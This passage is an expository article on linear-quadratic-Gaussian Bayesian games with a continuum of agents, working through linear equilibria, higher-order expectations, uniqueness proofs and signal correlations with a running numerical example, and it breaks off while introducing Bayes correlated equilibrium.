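# Linear-quadratic-Gaussian Bayesian games with a continuum of agents, and their Bayes correlated equilibria

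## The game, what the players know, and how a problem is put into this form

A linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) game is a game of incomplete information in which payoffs are quadratic, best responses are linear and all uncertain quantities are normally distributed. Economists use these games to study large groups whose members each choose a number, such as an output, a price or an amount to invest, without knowing some fact that matters to all of them. For example, the return to an investor in a new sector depends on how productive the sector will be, which no one knows exactly, and on how much other investors put in. Each investor therefore has to estimate both the sector's productivity and how much the others will invest.

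The usual way to predict behaviour in such a setting is to specify what every player knows and then solve for an equilibrium. The specification is hard to check because what players know may not be observable, and predictions can change a great deal when the assumed information changes. Bergemann and Morris (2013), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*, therefore asked what an analyst can predict from the payoffs without knowing what the players know. Their answer is the set of all joint distributions of actions and state that could arise under some assumption about the players' information. In LQG games, a short list of restrictions on means, variances and covariances describes that set.

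### Origins

The mathematics began with Roy Radner's 1962 study of teams, whose members share one objective but hold different information and cannot pool it before they act. He showed that with a quadratic objective and normal uncertainty, each member's best rule is linear in what that member observes. Players in a game have separate objectives, but linear rules solve their problem too, and Miyashita (2026), in *Identification of Information Structures in Bayesian Games*, still credits this class of games to Radner.

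In the 1980s economists used the same tools to study whether competing firms in an oligopoly would share their estimates of demand. Clarke (1983), in *Collusion and the Incentives for Information Sharing*, found that firms never have a mutual incentive to share unless they may also cooperate on strategy afterwards. Xavier Vives studied two firms facing uncertain linear demand in 1984, in work reprinted as *Duopoly information equilibrium* (2009). He found that if their goods are substitutes, firms that set quantities do best to withhold information whatever the rival does, while firms that set prices do best to share it. If the goods are complements, the results are reversed. Vives later studied markets with so many firms that none can move the price. His textbook chapter *Aggregation of Information in Simple Market Mechanisms* links these markets to Radner's teams, because the equilibrium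 yields the largest expected surplus for buyers and sellers together that is possible when each firm acts only on its own information.

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, used a related model to study what central banks should disclose, and argued that more precise public information can do harm. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, extended the payoffs to a general quadratic form that covers both lines of work. Authors in this tradition generally fixed the form of the players' information in advance and varied only its precision. Bergemann and Morris kept the payoffs but did not fix the form of the information.

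### The basic game and the information structure

Lifting it requires separating the basic game from what the players know, which a textbook game presents together. The basic game consists of the players, their actions, their payoffs and a prior distribution over the state. The players form a continuum, one for each number between 0 and 1, so no single player affects the average action. Each player chooses an action a, which can be any real number, and A denotes the average action. The state θ is the unknown quantity that affects payoffs. It is normal with mean μθ and variance σθ², and all players share this prior.

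The information structure is the joint distribution of the state and the signals that players receive before acting. A signal can be a forecast, a news report, a firm's own sales figures or a rumour about what others have heard. A basic game and an information structure together form a game of incomplete information, in which all players know this distribution but each sees only some of the signals.

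An information structure determines both how accurate each player's estimate of θ is and how strongly the estimates of different players are correlated, which affects how well one player can guess what another believes. Two populations can be equally well informed about θ even though everyone in one reads the same bulletin and each member of the other has a separate source. They will generally behave differently if members care about the average action.

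The most common information structure in this literature has two signals. Each player sees a private signal x = θ + ε, where the noise ε is independent across players, and all players see the same public signal y, which is θ plus noise. All the noise is normal with mean zero and independent of θ. The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance of its noise, written τx for the private signal and τy for the public one. The prior has precision τθ = 1/σθ².

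### From a quadratic payoff to three numbers

Suppose a player's payoff is quadratic in the player's own action, the average action and the state. Collecting the terms that contain a gives

u(a, A, θ) = ½Uaa a² + UaA aA + Uaθ aθ + Ua a + g(A, θ),

where the U's are constants and g holds everything that does not involve a. The player chooses a without knowing A or θ, and so maximises the expected payoff given the signals. Since one player among a continuum cannot move A, the derivative with respect to a treats A as fixed. Setting the expected derivative to zero gives the first-order condition

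Uaa a + UaA E[A] + Uaθ E[θ] + Ua = 0.

The solution is a maximum if Uaa is negative, which means that pushing one's own action further brings diminishing returns. Dividing through by −Uaa leaves

a = rE[A] + sE[θ] + k, with r = −UaA/Uaa, s = −Uaθ/Uaa and k = −Ua/Uaa.

Here r is the interaction parameter and k is a constant. Actions are strategic complements when r is positive, meaning that a player who expects others to do more wants to do more as well, and strategic substitutes when r is negative. When r = 0, each player faces a separate decision problem. The state sensitivity s can be positive or negative but not zero, since otherwise the state would not matter to anyone's choice.

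This rule depends only on the player's expectations of θ and of the average action. A player who thinks θ is equally likely to be 0 or 2 acts like one who is certain that it is 1, provided both expect the same average action. This property is special to quadratic payoffs and is a large part of why the games are tractable. Angeletos and Pavan suggest that the quadratic form can also approximate a wider class of concave payoffs.

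The function g does not appear in the best response, because no player can influence its terms. These may include terms in A², Aθ and θ², and Angeletos and Pavan also allow a term in the dispersion of actions around A. They still affect the players' welfare. Two economies can therefore have the same r, s and k, and so the same equilibrium under every information structure, while the same change in information helps players in one and hurts them in the other.

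### Beauty contests and markets

John Maynard Keynes compared financial markets to a newspaper beauty contest in which entrants try to pick the faces that other entrants will pick. Morris and Shin built a payoff in this spirit. A player loses (1 − r)(a − θ)² for being away from the state, with r between 0 and 1, and also loses r(L − L̄), where L is the mean squared distance between the player's action and everybody else's, and L̄ is the population average of L. Writing D for the dispersion of actions around A, a little algebra gives L = (a − A)² + D and L̄ = 2D. The payoff is then

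u = −(1 − r)(a − θ)² − r(a − A)² + rD.

The first-order condition is a = rE[A] + (1 − r)E[θ], so s = 1 − r and k = 0. The best action is a weighted average of the agent's expectations of the average action A and the fundamentals θ.

Bergemann and Morris use the same payoff without its last term, rD. This does not change how anyone plays, but it does change welfare. Suppose r = ½ and θ = 0, and everybody in one population plays 1, while in another half play 1 and half play −1. Every action is at distance 1 from the state in both populations. Under the original payoff, both average −½, because the contest over closeness to others is zero-sum. Without rD, the divided population averages −1 and the united one still averages −½. Using the shorter payoff to judge policy would therefore put a social value on conformity that Morris and Shin deliberately left out.

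The second problem is a market in which many small firms choose how much to produce before they know demand. Let the price be p = sθ + rA + k with r negative, so that more total output means a lower price, and let producing a cost ½a². Profit is

(sθ + rA + k)a − ½a²,

and the first-order condition equates marginal cost, which is a, with the expected price. That is already the rule a = rE[A] + sE[θ] + k. A firm that expects its rivals to produce a lot expects a low price and cuts back, hence the strategic substitutes. With price θ − βA and cost ½λa², the form that Vives uses in his chapter, r becomes −β/λ. A market in which price falls steeply with output, or in which marginal cost rises only slowly, thus has a strongly negative r.

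| Problem | Payoff | r | s | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty contest | −(1 − r)(a − θ)² − r(a − A)² + rD | r | 1 − r | 0 |
| Investment with spillovers | [(1 − q)θ + qA]a − ½a² | q | 1 − q | 0 |
| Quantity-setting firms | (θ − βA)a − ½λa² | −β/λ | 1/λ | 0 |
| Firms paying a tax at rate τ | (1 − τ)(θ − A)a − ½a² | −(1 − τ) | 1 − τ | 0 |

The investment problem comes from Angeletos and Pavan, who let each investor's return rise with total investment by a factor q below ½. If q equals the r of a beauty contest, players behave the same way in both games, so the games could not be told apart from data on actions and states. Yet Angeletos and Pavan find that more precise public information always raises welfare in the investment economy, which is not true of the beauty contest.

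In the last row, which follows an example of Miyashita's, a government takes a share τ of the price. Raising τ from zero to one half moves r from −1 to −½ and s from 1 to ½. A single policy can thus change how firms react both to one another and to demand, so a forecast of its effect has to account for both changes.

In the market version, a normal θ can take any value, so prices and quantities are occasionally negative. Vives accepts this for tractability and notes that suitable means and variances keep the probability of negative values small.

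### Complete information, and why r must be below 1

If everybody knows θ, the expectations drop out and each player's best response is a = rA + sθ + k. All players face the same problem and take the same action, so A = a, and solving gives

a = (k + sθ)/(1 − r).

The factor 1/(1 − r) measures the feedback among players. If sθ rises by one unit, each player wants to raise their action by one. When all do so, the average action also rises by one, which makes each player want to add a further r, then r², and so on. For r between −1 and 1, these increases add up to 1/(1 − r). With r = ½ the total is twice the initial increase, while in a market with r = −1 the formula gives half of it. In the tax example, output falls from θ/2 with no tax to θ/3 when the government takes half the price.

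At r = 1 the formula breaks down, and no equilibrium exists unless sθ + k is zero. Above 1 the formula still gives a number, but it is unreliable. Take r = 2, s = 1 and k = 0, so that a = 2A + θ. The formula gives a = −θ, so the equilibrium action falls as the state rises, even though every player wants a higher action in a higher state for a given A. Bergemann and Morris describe such an equilibrium as unstable, because if the average action moves away from it, players want to move even further away. They add that there would be several equilibria if actions were bounded. For example, if θ = 1 and actions must lie between −10 and 10, there are equilibria in which everyone plays −10, everyone plays −1, or everyone plays 10. The equilibrium appears unique only because actions are unbounded, as Angeletos and Pavan also note. All four authors therefore assume r < 1.

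They set no lower limit on r, and the equilibrium under complete information is unique however negative r is. Values below −1 still call for more care. Vives observes that players in his market can deduce the equilibrium by ruling out strategies that could never be sensible, but only if the slopes of supply and demand satisfy a condition that is r > −1 in the present notation. For more negative values, equilibrium requires players to have correct expectations about one another, which rationality and common knowledge of the game do not guarantee.

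### Equilibrium when players see only signals

Once θ is uncertain, a player needs a plan for every signal that might arrive. A strategy is such a plan, and a Bayes Nash equilibrium is a strategy for each player that is optimal given the player's signals and the strategies of the others. With a private signal x and a public signal y, a symmetric equilibrium is a function a(x, y) for which

E[u(a(x, y), A, θ) | x, y] ≥ E[u(a′, A, θ) | x, y]

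for all x and y and every alternative action a′. In an LQG game this is the same as requiring

a(x, y) = rE[A | x, y] + sE[θ | x, y] + k

for all x and y. The difficulty is that A is the average of a(x, y) over the population, so the unknown function appears on both sides. A player cannot form the expectation of A without knowing how others use their signals, and they are choosing how to use their signals in the light of what they expect from everybody else.

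Working out these expectations takes one fact from statistics. If two variables X and Z are jointly normal, the expectation of X given Z is a straight line in the observed value z:

E[X | Z = z] = E[X] + [Cov(X, Z)/Var(Z)] (z − E[Z]).

For a state observed through the private and the public signal, the corresponding formula is a weighted average of the signals and the prior mean, with the precisions as weights:

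E[θ | x, y] = (τx x + τy y + τθ μθ)/(τx + τy + τθ).

With all three precisions equal to 1 and a prior mean of 0, a player who sees x = 2 and y = 1 expects θ to be (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1. The player also expects the average private signal in the population to be 1, since other people's noise has mean zero. A player with an unusually high private signal thus expects others' private signals to be lower on average. Players don't have to guess what public signal others have seen, because everyone sees the same y.

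### A running example

A single set of numbers will serve for the calculations from here on. Let r = ½, s = ½ and k = 0, let θ be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let τx = τy = 1. This is the beauty contest with equal weight on the state and on the crowd, so each player's rule is

a = ½E[A] + ½E[θ].

For some information structures, this rule is enough to find the players' actions. If players have no signals, they all expect θ to be 0 and play 0, so actions have no variance. If everyone observes θ, all play a = θ, and an individual action has variance 1. If players see only the public signal y, they have the same information and so take the same action. Setting A = a in the rule, with E[θ | y] = y/2, gives a = y/2. The signal has variance 2, one unit from the state and one from its noise, so the action has variance ½ and a correlation of about 0.71 with the state.

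The basic game is the same in all three cases, but the variance of actions is 0, 1 or ½ depending on what the players know, which the analyst may be unable to observe. These cases are unusually easy to solve because every player knows exactly what the others will do. Once players have private signals, they no longer know this, and E[A] can no longer be replaced by the player's own action.

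## Solving the game when each player sees a private and a public signal

The standard way to find an equilibrium when players have private signals is to guess the form of everyone's strategy, compute each player's best response, and check that it has the same form. A linear strategy is the natural guess because, when the state and signals are jointly normal, the expected state is linear in the signals.

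### Finding the linear equilibrium

Suppose that every player follows

a(x, y) = α0 + αx x + αy y,

where α0, αx and αy are numbers still to find. The private signals in the population average to θ, since their noise is independent across players and has mean zero. The average action is therefore

A = α0 + αx θ + αy y.

The public signal stays in A together with its noise, because everybody sees the same y.

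If every player's action contains its own independent noise, actions vary so erratically across players that the ordinary integral over players may not exist, as Miyashita points out. He uses the Pettis integral instead, which defines the average action through its expected products with other random variables and so doesn't require summing the realised actions. Under this definition, independent noise averages to exactly zero, as it nearly does in a large finite population.

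A player with signals x and y expects the average action to be

E[A | x, y] = α0 + αx E[θ | x, y] + αy y,

and expects the state to be

E[θ | x, y] = (τx x + τy y + τθ μθ)/τ, where τ = τx + τy + τθ.

Putting both into the rule a = rE[A | x, y] + sE[θ | x, y] + k gives

a = k + rα0 + rαy y + (s + rαx)(τx x + τy y + τθ μθ)/τ.

This is again a straight line in x and y, so the guess has the right form. It is an equilibrium if the line that comes out is the line that went in, which requires the coefficients on x, the coefficients on y and the constants to match:

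- αx = (s + rαx)τx/τ
- αy = rαy + (s + rαx)τy/τ
- α0 = k + rα0 + (s + rαx)τθ μθ/τ

The first equation contains only αx and gives

αx = sτx/(τ − rτx).

It follows that s + rαx = sτ/(τ − rτx), and the other two equations then give

αy = [s/(1 − r)] · τy/(τ − rτx),

α0 = k/(1 − r) + [s/(1 − r)] · τθ μθ/(τ − rτx).

These are the coefficients that Bergemann and Morris report. The denominator τ − rτx equals (1 − r)τx + τy + τθ, which is positive whenever r < 1. Writing it this way allows a more readable version of the whole strategy:

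a = (k + sθ̂)/(1 − r), where θ̂ = [(1 − r)τx x + τy y + τθ μθ]/[(1 − r)τx + τy + τθ].

Each player takes the action that everyone would take under complete information if the state were θ̂. This θ̂ is calculated like the player's posterior mean of the state, but with (1 − r)τx in place of τx as the precision of the private signal.

In the running example τ = 3 and τ − rτx = 2.5, so αx = 0.5/2.5 = 0.2, αy = 1/2.5 = 0.4 and α0 = 0. A player who sees x = 2 and y = 1 plays 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. This is the best response, because the player expects θ to be 1 and the average action to be 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.6, and ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 1 = 0.8. The player chooses an action below 1 because they expect the others' private signals to be lower on average than their own.

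The same steps work for other normal signals, including several at once or private signals whose noise is partly shared. Ui and Yoshizawa (2013), in *Characterizing Social Value of Information*, write the vector of signal weights as

b = s(C − rD)⁻¹g,

where C is the covariance matrix of one player's signals, D holds the covariances between one player's signals and another's, and g holds the covariances of the signals with the state. In the example C has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, D has 1 everywhere except for a 2 in the public signal's place, and both entries of g are 1. The formula returns 0.2 and 0.4.

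### Beliefs about beliefs

A second route to the same answer makes no guess about the form of the strategy. Write Eᵢ for the expectation of player i, and Ē for the average of all players' expectations. Player i's rule is aᵢ = k + sEᵢ[θ] + rEᵢ[A]. Averaging the rule over players gives A = k + sĒ[θ] + rĒ[A]. Substituting the second equation into the first, and then into the result, again and again, produces

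aᵢ = k(1 + r + r² + …) + s(Eᵢ[θ] + rEᵢ[Ē[θ]] + r²Eᵢ[Ē[Ē[θ]]] + …).

The first expectation in the second bracket is the player's expectation of the state. The second is the player's expectation of what others expect on average, and the third adds another layer. Economists call these nested expectations higher-order expectations. Each further layer carries another factor of r because others' beliefs matter to the player only through their actions, which the player weights by r.

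With two signals the layers have a simple pattern. Let z be the estimate of θ from public information alone,

z = (τy y + τθ μθ)/(τy + τθ),

and let φ = τx/τ be the weight of the private signal in a player's own estimate, so that Eᵢ[θ] = φx + (1 − φ)z. The average of these estimates is φθ + (1 − φ)z. Player i does not know θ in this expression and replaces it with an estimate, which leaves φ²x + (1 − φ²)z. Every layer multiplies the weight on x by φ again, so the expectation of order n is

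φⁿx + (1 − φⁿ)z.

Morris and Shin prove this by induction for the case without prior information, where z = y. In the running example, φ = ⅓ and z = y/2. A player with x = 2 and y = 1 expects the state to be 1, the average estimate to be 2/3, and the average estimate of the average estimate to be 5/9. The sequence falls towards z = ½. The weight on the private signal shrinks to zero because the signal helps little in guessing what others believe, and even less in guessing what they believe about others.

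Multiplying each expectation by its power of r and adding them up gives a total weight on x of sφ/(1 − rφ), which equals sτx/(τ − rτx). The weight on y and the constant also match the earlier results. For the player in the example, the first term contributes 0.5 to the action, the second raises the total to 0.67 and the third to 0.74, and the total converges to 0.8.

The series converges only if r lies between −1 and 1. The deep layers are all close to z, so their contributions shrink only if the powers of r do. When r = −2, for example, the contributions of z grow in the pattern 1, −2, 4, −8, even though the matched coefficients are finite. An equilibrium then exists, but players cannot reach it by reasoning layer by layer. The lower limit of −1 also appears in Roger Guesnerie's 1992 analysis of whether competing producers can deduce the equilibrium from rationality alone.

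Higher-order expectations matter here because players have different information. By the law of iterated expectations, a person's expectation of their own later expectation is their expectation now. The average expectation across players does not have this property. If it did, every higher-order average expectation would equal the first-order one, and each player would play (k + sEᵢ[θ])/(1 − r). Morris and Shin trace the special influence of public information to this failure. They add, citing a 1998 result by Dov Samet, that the drift of higher-order expectations towards public information does not depend on normality.

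### Why there is no other equilibrium

Matching coefficients finds the only linear equilibrium, since each of the three equations has one solution. It cannot rule out equilibria in which actions are nonlinear functions of the signals. An analyst who wants to predict behaviour from payoffs and information needs to rule these out, because otherwise the same game could have several predictions.

Morris and Shin used the series of expectations as their proof. After n substitutions, there is still a remainder of rⁿ times a higher-order expectation of the average action. Angeletos and Pavan noticed that the proof assumes this remainder vanishes, which is not obvious when actions are unbounded. They suggested bounding the actions, but even then the argument covers only r between −1 and 1, which leaves out markets with strong substitutes.

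Radner's theorem on teams can be used to show that the equilibrium is unique. A team whose shared payoff is strictly concave in its members' actions has exactly one equilibrium, which is also its best joint strategy, and with quadratic payoffs and normal signals that strategy is linear. Ui and Yoshizawa construct a team whose members have the same best responses as the players in the game. Equilibria depend only on best responses, so the game has the same single equilibrium as the team. With n players, the team's payoff is strictly concave if r lies between −(n − 1) and 1, and a symmetry argument removes the need for the lower limit. In a separate note, *Radner's Theorem on Teams and Games with a Continuum of Players*, Ui and Yoshizawa (2013) show that Radner's theorem also implies existence and uniqueness of equilibrium with a continuum of players.

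There is a shorter proof as well. Ui (2015), in *Bayesian Nash Equilibrium and Variational Inequalities*, supposes that a game with finitely many players has two equilibria and subtracts the conditions for one from the conditions for the other. The idea carries over to the present game. Let d be the difference between a player's actions in two supposed equilibria, and let D be the average of d over the population. Subtracting one best-response rule from the other removes the terms in θ and k and leaves

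d = rE[D | x, y].

Multiply both sides by d, take expectations and average over players. The result is

E[d²] = rE[D²].

If r is zero or negative, the right-hand side cannot be positive, so d must be zero. If r is between 0 and 1, then E[D²] ≤ E[d²] because averaging cannot increase a mean square. It follows that E[d²] ≤ rE[d²], which is possible only if d is zero.

This proof requires actions to have finite variance, since otherwise the last inequality could have infinity on both sides. Ui and Miyashita both include this requirement in their definition of a strategy. Requiring finite variance also repairs Morris and Shin's argument for r between −1 and 1, because taking expectations and averages cannot increase the mean square of A, so the factor rⁿ drives the remainder to zero. The subtraction proof does not use the particular signals x and y, so equilibrium is unique under any information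 structure when r < 1, which matters once the information structure is unknown.

Miyashita's recent theorem is weaker in some respects but more general. It allows players to differ in their payoffs and in whom they respond to, and it places no limit on the sign or strength of the interaction. Almost every such game has exactly one equilibrium in linear strategies. The formulas above show where exceptions can arise. If r could exceed 1, the coefficients would still exist except at r = 1 and r = τ/τx, where a denominator is zero. In the running example, τ/τx = 3.

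### The weight on public information

Dividing one coefficient by the other gives

αy/αx = τy/[τx(1 − r)].

When r = 0, players weigh the signals by their precisions, and it makes no difference that one is private and the other public. With complements, the public signal gets more than this share because it helps predict both θ and what everybody else will do. In the running example, the signals are equally precise, but the public one gets twice the weight of the private one.

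With substitutes, the ratio shifts toward the private signal. In the untaxed market with price θ − A, where r = −1 and s = 1, the weights are αx = ¼ and αy = ⅛ when all precisions are again 1. A firm that reads good news about demand in the newspaper knows that its rivals have read it too and will expand, which will push the price down. Good news from its own customers is a weaker sign that rivals will expand. Morris and Shin find an early instance in Radner's study of teams, where two members lose more when their errors go in the same direction and so do best to rely on their private information.

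Angeletos and Pavan show how the tilt builds on itself. Consider a beauty contest and let δ = (τy + τθ)/τ be the share of public information, meaning the prior and the public signal together, in a player's estimate of the state. If everyone else gives public information a weight of γ, the best response is to give it the weight

δ + rγ(1 − δ).

In the running example, δ = 2/3. If others simply play their estimates of θ, they give public information a weight of 0.667, and the best response is to give it a weight of 0.778. If everyone does that, the best response rises to 0.796, and repeating this step brings the weight to 0.8, with 0.4 on the public signal and 0.4 on the prior.

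In this literature, "overweighting" a signal means giving it more weight than would be best for estimating θ alone. Players who do this still estimate θ correctly, and each one's action is optimal given what the others do. Whether the extra weight is bad for the group depends on parts of the payoff that do not affect anyone's choice, which is why Angeletos and Pavan warn against reading it as a flaw.

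The tilt also brings players' actions closer together and makes the average action vary more around the state. The complete-information action is θ both in the running example, where r = ½, and in a game with r = 0 and s = 1. Moving from r = 0 to r = ½ reduces the variance of individual actions around the average from 0.11 to 0.04 and raises the variance of the average action around θ from 0.22 to 0.32. Angeletos and Pavan prove that stronger complementarity always has both effects when the complete-information action stays the same.

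Morris and Shin find the same equilibrium in a model of prices that Edmund Phelps and Robert Lucas developed in the 1970s. Sellers on separate islands supply more when their own price is high relative to their guess of the average price elsewhere, and buyers demand more when they think the money supply is large. If b and c measure how strongly supply and demand react, the price that clears an island's market is

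a = rE[A] + (1 − r)E[θ], with r = b/(b + c),

where θ is now the money supply. Nobody in this economy wants to conform, yet prices lean towards public news about money exactly as actions do in a beauty contest.

### A muted response to the state

Under complete information the action rises by s/(1 − r) for each unit of θ. With noisy signals, a one-unit rise in θ raises both x and y by one unit, if their noise stays the same, and so changes the action by

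αx + αy = [s/(1 − r)] · [1 − τθ/(τ − rτx)].

This is smaller in absolute value than s/(1 − r) whenever the prior has positive precision. Bergemann and Morris call the shortfall attenuation. In the running example the response is 0.6 instead of 1, and in the untaxed market it is 0.375 instead of 0.5. The mean action is (k + sμθ)/(1 − r) for any precisions, because the constant α0 offsets the effect of the weaker response on the mean.

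The missing part of the response is the weight on the prior mean μθ. Every player knows μθ, so it acts like a second public signal with a fixed value, and complementarity raises its weight as it does the weight on y. In the running example, the prior mean has a weight of 0.4, compared with ⅓ in an estimate of θ.

This attenuation is easy to overlook when μθ = 0, because the prior mean drops out of the strategy a = 0.2x + 0.4y and a reader may mistake a prior mean of zero for a lack of prior information. With no prior information, τθ would be 0 and the weights would be ⅓ and ⅔, which add up to 1. Morris and Shin make that assumption, so players in their model show no attenuation, and their published weights do not apply to a game with a proper prior.

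Another common mistake is to let the public noise disappear when averaging over players. Writing the public signal as y = θ + ε, the average action in the running example is

A = 0.2θ + 0.4(θ + ε) = 0.6θ + 0.4ε.

Private noise cancels because each player has a different draw. Everyone has the same ε, so no number of players will cancel it.

On page 1275, Bergemann and Morris incorrectly state that the average action equals its complete-information value, (k + sθ)/(1 − r), for every realisation of the state. In the example, that would mean A = θ. But if θ = 2 and ε = −1, the public signal is 1 and the average action is 0.8, not 2. Even after averaging over the public noise, the average action is 0.6θ. The equation holds on average over all states, but not for each state separately. The covariance matrix on the same page gives the correct variance of A, including the public noise, and their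 later results are consistent with that matrix, so the error does not affect them.

### Variances and correlations in the example

The strategy determines the joint distribution of actions and the state. Three numbers describe its spread: v is the variance of an individual action, w is the variance of the average action, and c is the covariance of an individual action with the state. In the linear equilibrium they are

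- v = αx²/τx + αy²/τy + (αx + αy)²σθ²
- w = αy²/τy + (αx + αy)²σθ²
- c = (αx + αy)σθ²

In the running example, v = 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.56, w = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 and c = 0.6. The variance w of the average action is the game's volatility. The difference v − w = 0.04 is its dispersion, the variance of individual actions around the average. Omitting the public noise, which contributes 0.16, would understate volatility as 0.36.

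The actions of two different players have everything in common except their private noise, so the covariance between them is w. Their correlation is

ρaa' = w/v = 0.52/0.56 = 13/14, or about 0.93.

The correlation of one action with the state, ρaθ, has the square

ρaθ² = c²/(vσθ²) = 0.36/0.56 = 9/14, or about 0.64.

The fractions have a direct meaning. Of every 14 parts of the variance of an action, 9 come from the state, 4 from the public noise and 1 from the player's private noise. The squared correlation with the state counts the 9 parts, and the correlation between players counts those 9 and the 4 that come from public noise. For other parameter values the contributions of the state, the public noise and the private noise stand in the proportions

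[(1 − r)τx + τy]²/τθ : τy : (1 − r)²τx.

With a single precision doubled and everything else unchanged, the example becomes:

| | Both signals at precision 1 | τx = 2 | τy = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| αx | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| αy | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| v | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| w | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| c | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| State : public noise : private noise | 9 : 4 : 1 | 8 : 2 : 1 | 25 : 8 : 1 |
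| ρaa' | 13/14 ≈ 0.93 | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 | 33/34 ≈ 0.97 |
| ρaθ² | 9/14 ≈ 0.64 | 8/11 ≈ 0.73 | 25/34 ≈ 0.74 |

### What more precise signals do to the correlations

Doubling the precision of the private signal makes players' actions more correlated with the state but less correlated with each other. Although the variance of the private noise halves, players raise their weight on the signal from 0.2 to 0.33, so the noise's contribution to the variance of their actions grows from 0.04 to 0.056. They also put less weight on the public signal, which moves all their actions together.

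In the example, the correlation between actions is 1 when τx = 0, since everyone then acts on y alone. It falls to 0.906 at τx of about 2.8 and then rises. It is back at 13/14 when τx = 8, and it approaches 1 as the private noise vanishes, because players who all know θ take the same action. Two populations with the same correlation between actions may therefore have private information of very different quality. The correlation between actions and the state distinguishes them. At τx = 8, ρaθ² is 0.89, compared with 0.64 at the lower τx where the correlation between actions is also 13/14.

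Doubling the precision of the public signal raises both correlations. Players shift weight from x to y, so less private noise enters their actions, and they also know more about the state. Ui and Yoshizawa find that volatility, in the sense used here, rises with the precision of either signal. Dispersion always falls when the public signal becomes more precise, while a more precise private signal can raise or lower it. In the example, dispersion rises with τx until τx = 4 and then falls.

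Bergemann and Morris say that more precise public information greatly increases the correlation between actions and modestly increases their correlation with the state. This is accurate when there is little public information to begin with. If τx = 1 and τy goes from 0 to 0.1 in the running example, ρaa' rises from 0.50 to 0.65, while ρaθ² rises only from 0.50 to 0.51. The description is not accurate in the table, where doubling τy adds 0.04 to ρaa' and 0.09 to ρaθ², because the actions are already so strongly correlated that ρaa' has little room to rise.

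They also write that more precise signals of either kind raise the correlation between action and state. Their diagrams use r = ¼, for which this is true, but the proportions above show that it can fail for other values of r. A more precise public signal raises ρaθ² only if

τy > (2r − 1)(1 − r)τx.

The condition always holds when r is ½ or less. But with r = 0.8, τx = 10 and τθ = 1, adding a public signal of precision 1 lowers ρaθ² from 0.91 to 0.87. The players shift weight from their good private information to a poor public signal because others can see it too. The same expression appears in Morris and Shin's condition for public information to reduce welfare.

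Adding a private signal can also lower ρaθ², but only when actions are strong substitutes, with r below −1. For example, with r = −3, τy = 10 and τθ = 1, giving each player a private signal of precision 1 lowers ρaθ² from 0.91 to 0.88. Players want to avoid doing what everyone else does, so they rely so heavily on the private signal that too much of its noise enters their actions.

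## Replacing all possible signals by recommended actions

The formula for the signal weights, b = s(C − rD)⁻¹g, solves the game for any normal signals once the analyst specifies their covariances. With two signals per player, C, D and g contain eight different numbers. With ten signals they contain 120, and a player can have more than ten. Some signals may bear on θ only indirectly, and some may not be normal. An analyst who solved the game for one information structure at a time would never finish, and could not rule out a new result from the next one. Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2023), in *Convergence and Correlation in Large Games*, call describing all information structures for a continuum of players a "daunting task".

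We can avoid this problem because signals affect the outcome only through the actions they lead to. In the running example, a player who sees x = 2 and y = 1 plays 0.8, and so does a player who sees x = 0 and y = 2. An analyst who wants the joint distribution of actions and state doesn't need to tell these players apart. Bergemann and Morris therefore leave the signals out. They imagine a mediator who knows the state and privately recommends an action to each player, and they look for recommendations players would be willing to follow.

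### The definition in a finite game

*Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) develops the idea for games with finitely many players, actions and states. Player i's payoff uᵢ(a, θ) depends on the state θ and the action profile a, which lists one action for each player. The prior probability of state θ is ψ(θ).

A decision rule σ assigns a probability σ(a | θ) to every action profile in every state. The mediator observes the state, draws a profile from σ and tells each player only that player's own action. The rule is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if each player is willing to comply when the others do:

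Σ ψ(θ) σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | θ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0

for every player i, every recommended action aᵢ and every alternative aᵢ′. Here a₋ᵢ denotes the actions of the other players, and the sum runs over θ and a₋ᵢ. This condition is obedience. The weights ψ(θ)σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | θ) reflect what the recommendation itself reveals, since a player who hears aᵢ learns something about the state and about what others are probably doing. Dividing by the total probability of hearing aᵢ would turn the sum into a conditional expectation without changing its sign.

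The joint distribution of actions and state must also be consistent with the prior, since information does not change how often each state occurs. This means that the probabilities of all action profiles in state θ add up to ψ(θ). A rule that assigns each state a distribution over action profiles meets this requirement automatically.

### An example with two firms

Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, illustrate the definition with an investment game. Two firms decide whether to invest, and the state is good or bad with equal probability. A firm that stays out gets 0. In one numerical version, a firm that invests alone gets 0.9 in the good state and −1 in the bad state, and each firm gets 0.1 less if both invest.

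Firms without information stay out, because investing alone is worth ½ × 0.9 − ½ × 1 = −0.05 and investing together is worth less. Firms that know the state both invest when it is good and both stay out when it is bad. Now consider the following rule, which always leads at least one firm to invest:

| Who invests | Probability in the good state | Probability in the bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms | 1 | 0 |
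| Only firm 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Only firm 2 | 0 | ½ |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

A firm hears "invest" whenever the state is good and half the time when it is bad, so a firm that hears it believes the state is good with probability 2/3. In that case, the other firm invests if the state is good and stays out if it is bad. Complying is therefore worth 2/3 × 0.8 − 1/3 × 1 = 0.2, which is better than staying out. A firm that hears "stay out" knows that the state is bad and that its rival is investing, so investing would yield −1.1. Both obedience conditions hold, so the rule is a Bayes correlated equilibrium.

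No public signal can produce this outcome. Suppose both firms see the same message and nothing else. Exactly one firm must invest in the bad state, so any message that can occur there must determine which one. If either firm randomized on its own, both or neither would sometimes invest. Such a message cannot occur in the good state, where both firms invest. A firm that sees it therefore knows that the state is bad and does not invest. With public messages, the probability that at least one firm invests can reach at most 95%, because a firm is willing to invest alone only if the message is at most nine tenths as likely in the bad state as in the good one. Private recommendations reach 100% because the firm that invests in the bad state doesn't know that it is alone.

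### The definition for a continuum of players

In the symmetric game with a continuum of players, a Bayes correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution of an individual action a, the average action A and the state θ. Obedience requires that

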